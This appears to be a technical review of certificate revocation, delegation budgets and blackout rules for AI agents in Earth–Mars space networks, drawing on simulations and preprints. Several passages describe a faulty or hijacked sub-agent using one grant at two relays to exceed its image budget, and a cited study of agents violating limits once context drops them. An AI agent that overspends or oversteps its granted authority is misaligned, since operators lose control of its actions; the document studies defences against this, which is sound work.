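Certificates solved the problem of pairwise keys on Earth long ago. Under a public key infrastructure (PKI), the system of authorities that issue and revoke certificates, 6,200 satellites need only 6,200 key pairs. But a recipient must also check whether a certificate has been revoked, and on the internet it usually does this by contacting an authority it can reach in a fraction of a second.

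Many researchers have concluded that the usual ways of checking whether a certificate has been revoked cannot work over long, intermittent links. *Orbital Trust and Privacy* (Koisser, Mitev and colleagues, 2024) surveys sixteen revocation schemes that might suit space networks. It considers live queries unsuitable because they depend on an uninterrupted connection. It also objects to published lists of revoked certificates, because frequent lists use too much bandwidth, infrequent ones leave stolen keys in use, and a satellite that is out of contact misses both.

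Smailes and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the Swiss defense procurement agency armasuisse, disagree. They argue that researchers have carried over assumptions from networks on Earth in which devices meet unpredictably. In space, operators can calculate how spacecraft will move and plan each message's route. Space networks also consist of segments, such as all the spacecraft around Mars, whose members can communicate quickly with each other. If every segment has its own certificate authority, no device has to send a query to another planet.

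Both sides agree that a single authority on Earth is too far away. They also agree that predictable orbits are useful, since the 2024 survey lists them as an opportunity that no scheme had explicitly used. They differ mainly in how well connected they expect a segment to be and how many satellites they expect to miss an update.

### Ways to check a certificate

Smailes and colleagues built the KeySpace simulation framework to test their argument, and used it to compare six ways of checking whether a certificate is still valid. The first three are commonly used on the internet.

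- *Revocation list.* This is the status list described earlier. The recipient requests a new one when its stored copy expires.
- *Status query.* This is a live query about one certificate, which the recipient sends to its authority. The standard for it is the Online Certificate Status Protocol, or OCSP.
- *Stapled response.* The sender asks about its own certificate in advance and attaches the authority's signed answer to its message, so the recipient doesn't need to ask anyone.
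- *Validation in transit.* The sender routes the whole message through an authority, which attaches the certificate's status on the way. An IETF draft proposed this in 2016.
- *Hybrid.* Messages within a segment carry stapled responses. Messages between planets have to pass through a relay anyway, so an authority on the relay validates them in transit.
- *Parallel.* Within a segment, the sender transmits the message directly and a tiny signed one through the authority. The recipient holds the first until the second arrives with the certificate's status. Between planets, this works like the hybrid.

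Smailes and colleagues designed the last two. They also propose a "relay firewall", in which a relay that has received a revocation discards every message signed with the revoked key, even if the message carries a still-valid stapled response.

### What KeySpace simulated

The main simulated network covers Earth, the Moon and Mars. Earth has 66 satellites, arranged like the Iridium constellation, and 256 ground stations. Mars has just as many satellites as Earth but only 12 ground stations, while the Moon has the same number of stations as Mars and 8 satellites. Three antennas based on NASA's Deep Space Network connect Earth to one relay satellite at the Moon and one at Mars. Because these links are not always available, Smailes and colleagues ran each test from four starting times and averaged the results.

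They also simulated two smaller networks for comparison: the Earth constellation by itself, and a federation of 98 CubeSats (small standardized satellites) that can communicate with one another only when they are within 2,500 kilometers.

In the first test, every ground station contacted every other one for the first time. The simulation recorded how many messages arrived, how long they took, how much of that time certificate checks added, and how long the links stayed full. The table shows the average time added by the checks in the network of Earth, the Moon and Mars. (The preprint reports the last two methods only with local authorities.)

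| Method | One authority on Earth | An authority in every segment |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | 118.4 s | 24.3 s |
| Status query | 115.8 s | 4.9 s |
| Stapled response | 211.0 s | 7.1 s |
| Validation in transit | 67.5 s | 48.7 s |
| Hybrid | – | 6.6 s |
| Parallel | – | 2.0 s |

Local authorities cut the delay from status queries by 96 percent, to 4.9 seconds, slightly less than the 5.8 seconds the queries added in the network around Earth alone. Validation in transit performed badly because every message had to pass through the few links next to an authority, which became congested. The hybrid removed most of that congestion, but its messages still took 488 seconds on average to arrive, compared with 299 for status queries.

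Smailes and colleagues write that many messages fail when the only authority is on Earth, but their results list every message as delivered in all four runs with that setup. Their evidence against a distant authority is therefore the delay it causes.

The CubeSat results are much less favorable to their argument. With status queries, extra authorities reduced the delay only from 129 to 116 seconds. With revocation lists, they increased it from 78 to 87 seconds, and nearly 6 percent of messages had not arrived when the simulation ended. Local authorities help when a segment is well connected, but the CubeSats often had no path to one. The other side of the dispute is worried about this kind of network. A Mars network with 66 satellites would resemble the favorable case, but none exists. The survey agent has one relay overhead, and a ridge may block its rovers' line of sight to that relay.

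Some of the simulation's other assumptions are also optimistic. Every node has perfect information about current and future routes, and every link carries 100 megabits a second, whereas today's radio links from Mars carry a few megabits at most. But no node starts with stored answers, so the added delay would be smaller for agents that talk to each other regularly.

### Stolen keys and jammed relays

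In the second test, an attacker has stolen a legitimate user's private key and controls at least one node, such as a hijacked satellite. Someone discovers the theft, and an authority issues a revocation. Smailes and colleagues measure the "coverage time", which is the time from the revocation until no node in a given segment will accept anything the attacker sends.

With status queries, the coverage time is

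*T* = *R* − *m* − *q*

where *R* is the time the revocation takes to reach the recipient's local authority, *m* is the time the attacker's message takes to reach the recipient, and *q* is the time the recipient's query takes to reach the authority. The revocation only has to arrive before the query does. Suppose that Earth issues the revocation, the one-way delay to Mars is 22 minutes, and travel within a segment takes no time.

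- If the attacker is at Mars and the recipient is on Earth, *T* is −22 minutes. The recipient refuses even messages that the attacker sent 22 minutes before the revocation, because they are still on their way.
- If the attacker is on Earth and the recipient is at Mars, *T* is 0, because the message and the revocation travel side by side.
- If both are at Mars, *T* is +22 minutes.

The faulty sub-agent and B's relay are in the third situation. A local authority can answer the relay quickly, but only with information that has already arrived from Earth. During a conjunction, an authority at Mars would sign each new answer but base it on old information. The relay could mistake the recent signature for recent information unless the answer also stated when the authority last received information from Earth.

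The next table gives coverage times in minutes, with and without jamming. The jammer here destroys half of the messages on the links between planets, and the network resends each lost message until it gets through.

| Method, with local authorities | No jamming, mean | No jamming, longest | Jamming, mean | Jamming, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list or status query | −1.7 | 24.0 | 44.5 | 107.7 |
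| Stapled response | 22.8 | 23.5 | 68.0 | 95.4 |
| Parallel with relay firewall | −1.8 | 23.9 | 11.6 | 60.1 |

Stapling does worse on average because the sender requests the certificate's status, and here the sender is the attacker. An attacker at Mars can keep getting "good" responses from the local authority until the revocation arrives there, and can attach them to messages for Earth.

The firewall makes almost no difference to the best results without jamming, but under heavy jamming it cuts the average coverage time to about a quarter of the time with status queries. It cannot help when attacker and victim are on the same side of the relay, so the longest coverage time is still an hour. Jamming the links around an authority added a few seconds at most. All these figures assume that a message eventually gets through. KeySpace does not simulate a complete blackout, in which no revocation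 would arrive.

Smailes and colleagues recommend the parallel method with firewalls, but they note that it creates a new weakness. Recipients have to store each message until its status arrives, so an attacker could fill their memory with messages whose status never comes. A recipient could limit this by switching to an ordinary status query after a time.

### Revocation data that neighbors pass on

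The main alternative to local authorities is gossip, in which neighboring nodes pass data to each other, as Chotkan and colleagues did with revocation lists. *V’CER* (Koisser, Jauernig and colleagues, 2022) reduces the size of such data with a Merkle tree, which condenses any number of certificates into one hash.

Take an authority with four valid certificates. It computes their hashes, *h*₁ to *h*₄, and combines them in pairs:

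*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁ || *h*₂)

*h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃ || *h*₄)

root = H(*h*₁₂ || *h*₃₄)

The authority signs the root and distributes it. To show that the third certificate is valid, its holder sends the certificate with *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The verifier hashes the certificate to get *h*₃, repeats the last two calculations and compares the result with the signed root. Doubling the number of certificates adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for one certificate among a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

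To revoke the fourth certificate, the authority replaces *h*₄ with a placeholder and signs the new root. The fourth certificate then no longer has a valid proof. The third certificate's proof also stops working, because it contains the old *h*₄, but its holder can get the new value from an up-to-date neighbor. A malicious neighbor cannot supply a false value unnoticed, because the root computed from it would not match the signed root.

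V'CER needs less than 3 kilobytes of storage on each device in a network with a million certificates. Its developers ran it on OPS-SAT, an experimental European Space Agency (ESA) satellite, and two small computers on the ground. The satellite took 0.23 seconds to check a proof, 0.45 seconds to repair one and 4.5 seconds to process twenty updates. The test shows that a satellite can do the calculations over a real, intermittent link, but it involved too few satellites to measure how revocations spread among many.

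In a simulation of a million devices, more than 93 percent of the outdated ones repaired their proofs without contacting the authority, even when half the devices missed each update. To do this, an outdated device needed to meet about ten up-to-date ones on average. Each simulated device met five random others an hour, whereas B's relay would only ever meet the lander and the two rovers, which a blackout also cuts off.

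Smailes and colleagues object that Merkle trees need more computing power than ordinary methods, and that V'CER would need a translation layer to work with certificate systems on Earth. The 2025 conference design partly addresses the second objection by using standard certificates and putting the proofs in optional fields of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. The data that satellites swap when they meet is also simpler, with a 4-byte timestamp and 2 bytes for each operator, or 14 bytes in total for a network with five operators.

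Koisser and colleagues tested this version in a simulation of 6,200 satellites in Earth orbit, divided among five operators and served by 33 ground stations. Over four simulated weeks, they issued 28 revocations, and 3 percent of the satellites missed each first announcement. With gossip, a revocation reached 96 percent of the network within about 12 seconds. A conventional revocation list took about 50 minutes to reach 97 percent, and the remaining satellites kept using their old lists until these expired after 24 hours. Even with gossip, a few satellites took a long time to get a missing update because they had trouble reaching the ground.

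The paper's abstract describes the improvement as "orders of magnitude", which is fair for most satellites in this comparison. But the simulated revocation-list scheme had no way to find and update satellites that missed a list, and the comparison does not include local authorities that answer queries. KeySpace does not compare against V'CER. Nobody seems to have tested both approaches on the same network, so the published numbers don't settle the dispute.

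### Trust services in orbit

Yasmin and colleagues also want to move authorities closer to the spacecraft that need them, and describe two ways to organize this. As of their May 2026 preprint, no certificate authority or validation service was operating in space.

In their first scheme, authorities on the ground continue to issue certificates, and a "validation authority" in orbit only checks them. Each agency keeps its own certificate system. A "bridge" authority on the ground connects these systems by exchanging certificates with each agency's main authority, and it sends the latest revocations to the validation authority. When a satellite encounters an unknown party, it forwards that party's certificate to the nearest validation authority. The validation authority follows the signatures back to the bridge, checks dates, revocations and each agency's rules, and returns a signed answer.

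The second scheme puts the issuing authority in orbit too. A satellite launches with a certificate from the ground that proves who it is, and exchanges this in space for a working certificate. At Mars, such an authority could give a certificate to a sub-agent that the survey agent starts during a blackout. (With a chain of grants, the survey agent can do much the same by signing for the sub-agent's key itself.)

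The preprint focuses on orbits near Earth and offers designs and estimates of communication delay as a baseline for future systems. It assumes that the orbiting service is trustworthy and always available. Yasmin and colleagues expect missions to use certificates that last one to three years, so missions would need a way to revoke them before they expire.

### Names as keys, and shared ledgers

Identity-based encryption needs no certificates. A node's name is its public key, so anyone who knows the name can encrypt a message to it without looking anything up. An authority computes the matching private key and gives it to the node. This suits slow links, because a scientist on Earth could encrypt a file for "rover-2, April" before exchanging any messages with the rover. In the version the 2024 survey describes, a root authority supervises one authority per region. Keys are valid only for a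 set period, and a node's key is revoked by not issuing the next one.

However, the authority knows every private key it issues, so it could read any node's messages or sign in the node's name. Competing agencies would find this hard to accept. The survey found neither a security analysis nor an evaluation in the paper that proposed this version. Smailes and colleagues add that nodes must receive extra secrets over a separate channel, and they see no need for the method when nodes can reach a local authority.

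Functional encryption is a family of methods that includes identity-based encryption. In some forms, a key opens only the files that match a rule, such as "radar data from sector 2". Agency A could use this to let only certain teams read the data it stores on B's relay. But functional encryption only controls who can read data, so the relay would still need another way to decide whose requests to accept.

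Other researchers would keep identities on a shared ledger. Bernal, Ledesma and colleagues evaluate such a system for small connected devices, such as sensors, that communicate through satellites in low orbit. Each device has a decentralized identifier and carries verifiable credentials. The records are on IOTA, a ledger that links entries in a web instead of a single chain of blocks and needs no energy-intensive mining. Operators can create, check, deactivate and reactivate an identity. The system is designed for links that drop out and come back, but a deactivation would still have to reach the verifier. The 2024 survey raises the same difficulty with an earlier blockchain scheme for satellites, which assumes reliable access to the chain.

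### Standards for keys in space

None of these approaches has become the standard. Bundle Protocol Security, which the IETF published in 2022, defines how to sign and encrypt the bundles that travel through store-and-forward networks. It assumes that another system supplies the keys but does not recommend one. Engineers submitted several drafts on key management between 2007 and 2016. One from 2016 requires that it have no single point of failure, tolerate delays in revocation and never depend on a timely answer from a central authority.

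Space agencies coordinate their technical standards through the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS). In 2024 it published an experimental specification for an Intergovernmental Certification Authority, which spacecraft with different owners could use as a common root. The specification calls updating and revoking certificates "two of the most critical operations to maintain security". It allows both to happen at different rates than on Earth because contact is brief and spacecraft have little bandwidth, memory and processing power.

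The new authority is meant to replace years of negotiation between governments and companies with one central organization. Koisser and colleagues object that all members would have to accept that organization's policies and depend on a single point of failure they don't control. ESA invited proposals for certificate systems for large constellations and supported Koisser and colleagues' decentralized design.

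A standard for space also has to allow for changes in cryptography. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends RSA-2048, the signature method in KeySpace, only through 2030, and a spacecraft launched today may still be working after that. A large quantum computer could also forge RSA-2048 signatures. The 2025 design gives each certificate two keys, one conventional and one that should resist quantum computers. Its simulation uses ML-DSA-87, a quantum-resistant method whose signatures are 4,627 bytes long, 18 times the length of RSA-2048 signatures. A signature of that size adds little to a large image, but a status answer in KeySpace is only 142 bytes before the signature.

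### Who runs the authority at Mars

An authority at Mars needs a signing key at Mars, and a thief may be able to steal it by hijacking the spacecraft that holds it. In KeySpace, any authority may report whether any certificate in the network is valid, so someone who stole one authority's key could declare stolen certificates valid on all three worlds. The simulation results do not include this risk, because the simulated attacker has only an ordinary user's key. To recover, Earth would have to revoke the authority's own certificate, and that message would be subject to the same delays and blackouts as any other. Smailes and colleagues accept that operators with high security needs may prefer a central authority despite the delay.

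An operator can limit the damage by letting the authority at Mars check certificates but not issue them, as in Yasmin and colleagues' first scheme, and by limiting its authority to agents at Mars. It could also divide the signing power among several spacecraft, so that a thief would have to take over more than one. The spacecraft could then sign only when enough of them were in contact with one another. Koisser and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for V'CER when several authorities share control.

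The owners also have to agree on who operates it. B could run the authority on its relay, which every agent at Mars uses anyway. But B could shut out A's agents by declaring their certificates revoked, or refuse to revoke a paying customer's stolen certificate. If A ran it on the lander, B would depend on A for information about A's agents, as it already does, but a third agency might not want A to decide whether its spacecraft can be trusted. A company running the authority would have to obey its home country's courts, which might order it to revoke a foreign agency's certificates. The 2024 survey concludes that the parties distrust one another too much to rely on any single authority.

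In the 2025 design, each organization therefore keeps its own root authority and adds an "arbiter" that checks certificates from the others. When A issues a certificate for a new lander, A's arbiter sends it to B's. B's arbiter confirms that the certificate does not claim to belong to one of B's spacecraft and signs the certificate's hash. A stores this acknowledgment on the lander, which shows it to B's relay at first contact. The relay can check it offline with B's own key. This is meant to prevent cases like one that Koisser and colleagues cite from the internet, in which a French authority issued false certificates for google.com.

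An acknowledgment means only that B saw no conflict when A issued the certificate. B cannot withdraw the acknowledgment, which lasts as long as the certificate. If the arbiters are on Earth, they also cannot acknowledge a certificate that an authority at Mars issues during a blackout, so B's relay would have to refuse the new agent or accept it without B's approval.

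## Shared limits and several sources of authority

A grant for 200 images holds a faulty sub-agent to 200 images because B's relay counts all of them. Suppose that agency A also buys service from company C, which has its own relay at Mars, and that the two relays cannot exchange messages. They can still enforce a limit on the *kind* of data, since each relay will refuse radar data if the grant allows only images. They cannot enforce a limit on total *quantity*, because each relay counts only the images it receives. If the grant allows 100 images, the sub-agent can present it to both relays and send 100 through each, or 200 in all, even though both relays count correctly. With *n* isolated verifiers, a limit of *L* permits up to *n* × *L*. The same problem arises with propellant drawn from two depots, money spent at two shops or commands sent to two machines.

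Attenuation does not prevent this, because both relays receive the same genuine grant and neither exceeds it. Zhu and Wang point out in an October 2026 preprint, *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, that two agents can hold the same narrow permission even though only one of them may use the last unit. Some token formats do not track total spending. In *AIP*, a budget is the most that one token may authorize, and the software that runs the agents has to add up the spending because the verifier does not.

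Even a verifier that keeps a total can allow overspending if two requests read the balance at the same moment. *Provable Authority*, a white paper from the company ChainIT, describes a service that reserves the amount in one indivisible step and then issues a single-use credential for that exact transaction. Reserving the amount requires a connection to whoever holds the balance.

### Dividing the budget in advance

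A can prevent double use by signing two grants, one for 50 images at B's relay and one for 50 at C's. Each grant must name its relay. Giving 50 images to each rover would not be enough, because each rover could use its 50 at both relays and the total would again be 200.

When the budget is divided, one relay may run out while the other has some left. Suppose A allots 50 images to each relay, and the rovers need to send 70 through B's and 20 through C's. The total of 90 is within the budget of 100, but B's relay refuses 20 images while C's has 30 left over. A can instead divide the budget according to forecast demand, such as 75 for B and 25 for C, but the forecast may be wrong.

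No other rule avoids this choice. Suppose A leaves the last image unassigned, for whichever relay needs it. B's relay cannot tell whether C's relay has already used that image, so if each relay would accept it, both may do so. Zhu and Wang use this argument to show that a unit can safely be used during a partition only if it belongs to one side beforehand.

Database designers call this method escrow and used it long before AI agents existed. Leftover units can move only after their holder has given them up. If A reassigns C's 30 images to B's relay before C's relay confirms that it has canceled them, both relays may honor them. During a blackout, A cannot get that confirmation, so the original split stands unless the relays can reach each other.

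### When nobody knows whether a payment went through

Agents that split a shared limit can still exceed it when messages are lost or delayed. In an example from Zhu and Wang, a coordinating agent may make two payments and assigns one to each of two workers. The first worker pays. The second sends its payment request but never receives a reply. The coordinator waits, concludes that the second worker has stopped running, and reassigns its payment to the first worker, which makes it. Then the delayed request goes through, and the agents have made three payments on a budget of two.

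Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep a unit charged from the moment a request may have left until signed evidence shows what happened to it. Waiting never releases a unit, however long the wait. Their ledger puts every unit in one of six categories:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Units in transit are on their way to another agent. Reserved units belong to an action the agent has not yet sent, and quarantined units belong to an action whose outcome is unknown. The agent has spent the committed units and permanently written off the forfeited ones.

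Suppose a rover with an allotment of 50 images has sent 20 and loses contact with the relay while sending 10 more. Its ledger then shows 20 committed, 10 quarantined and 20 available. The rover can still use the 20 available images, but the 10 stay frozen until the relay confirms what it received, which doesn't require contact with Earth. If the relay never answers, the rover has to write off the 10.

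Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with model-checking software, which tries the possible orders of events in a small version of a system. They also deliberately crashed two programs that were using a database. Spending stayed within the budget in every sequence they tried, and the checks detected the fault in a deliberately broken version that refunded units after a timeout. The tests involved no outside service or hosted language model, and the guarantee assumes that every payment passes through a gateway that enforces the rules.

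### A counter inside the agent's hardware

Researchers who design offline digital money call this problem double spending. *Perspectives on Objectives and Design Principles in Offline Payments* (2025) concludes that signatures cannot prevent it offline, and neither can zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The most prominent practical candidate for preventing it is tamper-resistant hardware, which keeps the count on the spender's side instead of the verifier's. In *Intrinsic Value Modules* (2026), a protected module runs fixed code and stores a balance and a signing key. The computer around it can request a payment but cannot set the balance. *The offline digital currency puzzle solved by a local blockchain* (2023) builds on a design in which the payer's and payee's hardware both advance a counter with every transaction.

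A could load a balance of 100 images into such a module on the lander. For each image, the module would subtract one from the balance and then sign a payment. Each payment would name one relay, so the survey agent could not show it to the other. Either relay could check the signature offline, and A would not have to guess how to split the budget between them. The rovers would need their own modules and balances, or would have to get each payment from the lander.

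This arrangement depends on the hardware being secure. *PayOff* (2024) warns that one compromised device could create unlimited counterfeit money without detection, and *On the Operational Resilience of CBDC* (2025) adds that, without further safeguards, recipients could not tell it from real money. An attacker could study the same model of chip on Earth, even though a lander on Mars is hard to tamper with. The manufacturer is also a risk, because in most designs it could in principle double-spend on any scale. B and C can limit the damage by each accepting at most 100 images from A's agents, so that a broken module could lead them to accept no more than 200 in total.

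The remaining option is to accept some double use and reconcile the accounts once contact resumes. *Digital Euro* (2026), a critique of the European Central Bank's plans, argues that a payment system cannot both work offline and rule out double spending. It notes that the bank itself has proposed checking for forgeries when offline money returns to an online account. An older form of electronic cash, based on the cryptographer David Chaum's work, normally detects double spending only when someone deposits the money.

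At Mars, both relays would send A their signed records after the blackout. A would find 200 images against a budget of 100, and the signatures would show which agent's key had signed for them. Checking the records afterward works for relay service if the contracts state who pays for the extra 100 images, but not for propellant, which can't be returned to the depots once it is used.

### From a time limit to a number of actions

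An expiry time limits how long a withdrawn grant keeps working, but not how much an agent does with it. The largest possible number of actions is

actions = rate × lifetime

In the minute before a credential expires, a person who makes one request a second can make 60 requests, while an agent that makes 10,000 a second can make 600,000. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026), a preprint by an engineer at the login company Okta, argues that security planning for agents must therefore take their speed into account. For Deochake's workers, which made about four calls a second, a 40-second exposure window allows about 160 calls, and a two-week window allows about 4.8 million.

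An issuer can limit a credential to *n* actions, after which the agent must request another. If the issuer revokes the grant in the meantime, the agent can take at most *n* more actions, however fast it works. Parakhin simulated an agent that performed 100 actions per time step and lost its authority at the start. The agent performed 6,000 unauthorized actions with a credential that expired after 60 steps, 500 when the issuer announced the revocation and the announcement took five steps to arrive, and 50 with a credential limited to 50 uses.

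These results follow from the inputs (100 × 60, 100 × 5, and 50), so the simulation confirms the arithmetic but does not show that the inputs are typical. In another scenario, with ten slower agents, use limits allowed 32 unauthorized actions on average, slightly more than the 30 under expiry. The case for use limits is therefore strongest for fast agents.

Smaller limits mean more frequent renewals. An agent with 50 uses per credential needs an extra round trip for 2 percent of its actions, and an agent with 10 uses needs one for 10 percent. The rovers cannot renew during a conjunction, so *n* has to cover all the work that A wants done in those two weeks. The relay can also cap the rate. At 100 images a day, a rover can send at most 1,400 in 14 days.

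The limit holds only if one reliable counter covers all the uses. With two isolated relays, A must again divide the budget. Parakhin also concedes that the limit caps the number of actions but not the harm, because a hijacked agent could choose the 50 most damaging actions. One wrong drilling command may do more harm than a thousand useless photographs, so A should set a separate limit for each kind of action.

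### A rover with two sources of authority

Some agents receive authority from more than one party. Suppose that agency D has a weather station near the lander and also pays B to carry images. Rover 1 photographs dust clouds for D as well as ice for A, and runs a helper program that sends some of its images. Permission to send images through B's relay then passes along six links:

- Agency A → survey agent
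- Survey agent → rover 1
- Survey agent → rover 2
- Agency D → weather station
- Weather station → rover 1
- Rover 1 → image helper

If the survey agent withdraws its grant to rover 1, should the relay still carry rover 1's images? *VERA*, a preprint from August 2026, answers yes, because D's permission still reaches the rover through the weather station. Under its rule, an agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path connects it to a root that the verifier trusts. For a graph of delegations *G* and a set of withdrawn links *R*, the agents that lose their authority are

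lost = reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *R*)

where reach(*G*) means all agents connected to a trusted root, and the minus sign removes those that are still connected afterwards.

| Withdrawn link | Agents that lose authority |
|---|---|
| Survey agent → rover 1 | None |
| Weather station → rover 1 | None |
| Both of these | Rover 1 and the image helper |
| Agency A → survey agent | The survey agent and rover 2 |

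Software can easily get the third row wrong. Neither withdrawal cuts off any agent on its own, so a relay that checks each one against the original graph and combines the results revokes nothing. The relay has to remove both links before it checks which agents are still connected. *VERA* compared the two methods on 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals in random graphs of 80 agents. Combining separate results missed at least one agent in 21 percent of cases. The test deliberately picked links to agents with several sources of authority, so the mistake would be rarer among withdrawals in general.

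Two simpler rules also fail. Cutting off every agent below the withdrawn link would stop rover 1 and its helper, even though D still wants them to work. Cutting off only the agents in A's own records can miss agents elsewhere. For example, if rover 2 had passed its permission to a program run by D, that program would keep its access.

*VERA*'s main test used 500 runs of sample workflows in LangGraph, a framework for building systems of several agents. In 320 withdrawals, the affected agent had another valid path of authority. The new rule kept the agent in all of them, whereas cutting off every agent below the withdrawn link always removed it. In all 880 cases whose effects crossed from one organization to another, a withdrawal confined to one organization's records missed at least one affected agent. But the 500 runs repeat 25 combinations of workflow and input, all written for the test.

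A verifier can apply the rule offline if it holds the organizations' public keys, the signed links and the revocations. Checking the signed proof for a graph of 2,000 agents took 0.46 seconds. But the result reflects only the revocations the verifier has already received, and *VERA* leaves their delivery to other systems. Its full proof also uses a signed list of all agents that hold authority, so someone would have to sign a new list if an agent joined during a blackout.

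The rule works badly for A if A withdraws the grant because rover 1 is faulty, since the rover still has access through D's permission. A would then have to revoke the rover's own identity credential, which ends its access by every path. The rule is also wrong for actions that need both agencies' approval, such as drilling at a shared site, where either agency should be able to stop the work by withdrawing its approval.

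Separate permissions can combine to allow an action that nobody approved. A might let rover 1 read A's unpublished radar archive, while D lets the rover send files to D's ground station, but neither has approved sending A's archive to D. In their work on self-modifying agents, Zhu and Wang therefore require one source of authority to cover the complete action, including the data and the destination. A shared budget should also not be counted twice. If two grants to rover 1 refer to the same 30 images, the rover may send 30, not 60.

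### When a revocation is complete

Work may continue even after a revocation has reached every agent. Suppose that in an ordinary week, A withdraws its grant to the survey agent, which confirms the order and shuts down. Forty of the agent's images are still in the relay's queue, it has booked relay time for the next day, and rover 2 still has a list of drives to carry out. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, a September preprint, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue that a confirmed cancellation, a revoked token or a stopped program does not show that such work has ended. In outline, their protocol works as follows.

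1. *Cut.* A's ledger marks the grant as retired, and A issues nothing further under it.
2. *Fence.* Every component that carries out actions, such as the relay's transmitter or a rover's motor controller, installs a barrier. From then on it refuses requests under the retired grant, including those already in a queue.
3. *Account.* Each queued task, reservation and message in transit must reach a recorded end. If a component accepted an action before its fence was in place, it signs a receipt for it.
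4. *Decide.* The revocation is complete, not complete, or indeterminate. It is not complete if some work under the old grant is known to be live, and it is indeterminate if evidence is missing. A timeout never counts as completion.

Work may continue if another source also authorizes it. If rover 1 was using A's grant to take a picture that D had also authorized, the system can move the task to D's grant. It has to make a new authorization decision and switch grants in one indivisible step, for exactly the remaining task. Otherwise, the rover could keep using A's retired authority under D's name.

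The preprint's tests cover 17 cases on a local system, and all gave the expected result. An action scheduled earlier still went through in two runs that only canceled the task and in one run with a cut but no fence. Fences blocked it in four other runs, including one after a restart. A separate checking program rejected all 44 falsified records. The tests show that the mechanism follows its rules, but they don't show whether existing services could support it, because the actions had no real effects and no outside service took part.

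At Mars, the steps depend on contact in different ways.

| Step | Contact needed |
|---|---|
| A retires the grant in its own ledger | None |
| The survey agent stops signing new grants | A's message must reach the survey agent |
| The relay and motor controllers install fences | A's message must reach each of them |
| An installed fence refuses old requests | None |
| Rover 1's task moves to D's grant | Current evidence that D's grant still stands |
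| A confirms that the revocation is complete | Reports from every component must reach A |

The second row differs from the preprint, which assumes that every new delegation passes through the issuer's ledger, so the cut stops them all at once. The survey agent signs grants offline, so it can keep creating sub-agents with retired authority until A's message arrives.

Liu and colleagues, whose October experiment with blocked gateways showed that a stored revocation may have no effect, divide the path into six stages:

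- **C0:** The issuer records the revocation.
- **C1:** The issuer's system queues it for sending.
- **C2:** A receiving server acknowledges it.
- **C3:** That server checks and stores it.
- **C4:** Every gateway enforces it and confirms this.
- **C5:** Independent records show that no forbidden action took effect during a set period.

They count a revocation as complete only when C0, C4 and C5 all hold. They repeated the gateway experiment 30 times on each of two separately built sets of 16 cloud computers. The same calls got through every time, and none did once the blocked path was restored. The results repeated exactly because of how they assigned calls to gateways. They also compared three definitions of completion on eight fault scenarios, in only one of which the revocation was complete. Stopping at C3 gave seven false reports of completion, stopping at C4 gave five, and the full definition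 gave none. They had designed the scenarios to test these distinctions. Even the full definition covers only the gateways, calls and period listed in advance.

During a blackout, a revocation by A gets no further than C1. If commands resume when the distance is greatest, A must wait at least the 44-minute round trip plus the observation period before confirming that the revocation is complete.

The two preprints can disagree about actions between A's decision and the message's arrival. If the relay accepts an image in that interval, Zhu and Wang still allow the revocation to count as complete once the relay has signed a receipt. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, the image is a violation if the observation period began at A's decision. With a 22-minute delay, almost any active agent would cause such a violation, so A would do better to start the period when the fences are in place and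 count the earlier actions separately.

Neither definition covers motion that has already begun. If a motor controller accepts a two-hour drive a minute before its fence takes effect, the revocation can be complete while the rover is still driving. A can reduce this risk by having the controller authorize the drive in short steps, so that the fence stops the rover at the next step.

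## Authority set in advance for periods without contact

Before a blackout, agency A has to decide what an agent may do on its own and what it must do once that permission runs out. For example, a limit that stops a rover at its next short step may leave it halfway up a loose slope.

### Rules to carry into a blackout

A signed scope states which actions an agent may take, where, and until when. For a blackout, A also has to limit the agent's resources, list the situations in which the agent must ask, and choose what happens if nobody answers. The rules for the sub-agent in sector 2, whose blackout begins on April 12, might look like this.

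| Rule | During the blackout |
|---|---|
| Actions | Drive, take images, send images and health reports, but never drill |
| Area | Sector 2, on slopes of less than 15 degrees |
| Period | April 12 to 26 |
| Resources | At most 1,400 images, and a battery charge of at least 40 percent |
| Ask first | Before crossing loose sand and after any wheel fault |
| If no answer comes | Park on level ground, keep the electronics warm, send one health report a day |

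How long the rover should wait for an answer depends on the link. In an ordinary week, a reply can take 85 minutes at the greatest distance, so a rover that gave up after an hour would abandon questions whose answers were already on their way. During a conjunction no reply can come, so the rover should go straight to the last rule. That rule must not expire on April 26 with the others, because if commands resume two days late, the rover will have lost its permission to drive but will still need to heat its electronics.

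*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes a similar list for companies, called an operating envelope, which specifies the actions an agent may take and when it must refer a decision to a person. The company must also write down how each technical control behaves when it fails. The paper illustrates the method with a fictional bank but does not test it. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) sorts actions by whether someone can undo them. An agent may collect logs, diagnose known failures and prepare a rollback without asking, but a responsible person decides whether to roll back. This preparation suits a blackout because A can choose a prepared option in a single message when contact resumes.

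Lamprecht's *Disconnected and Austere Operations* describes a draft design for a commercial system in which drones carry authorizations for use offline. A server issues every authorization while the drone is online, signing a file of roughly 2 to 6 kilobytes that sets the permitted area, altitude band and time window. The window may cover one flight or several days of work in a region. In case somebody sets the clock back, a protected chip stores the last signed time it received and does not sign the drone's broadcasts if the current time appears earlier. If satellite time jumps suddenly, the drone only marks its broadcasts as "time-degraded", and inspectors on the ground place less confidence in them.

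A language-model agent should not hold the only copy of its rules. During a long task, the software around the model shortens or drops old text, and may remove a limit set in the first hour. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on simulated tasks in 16 domains, varying the pressure to reach the goal, the state of the information about the agent's limits, and whether an unsafe action was available. Restoring the original limits reduced the rate of violations to zero, even where the agent could still have carried out the unsafe action. A simulation can't guarantee the same result for a rover, but A can store a second copy of the rules in the motor controller, which blocks a forbidden drive even if the model has lost the rule against it.

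### Stop, continue or move to a safe state

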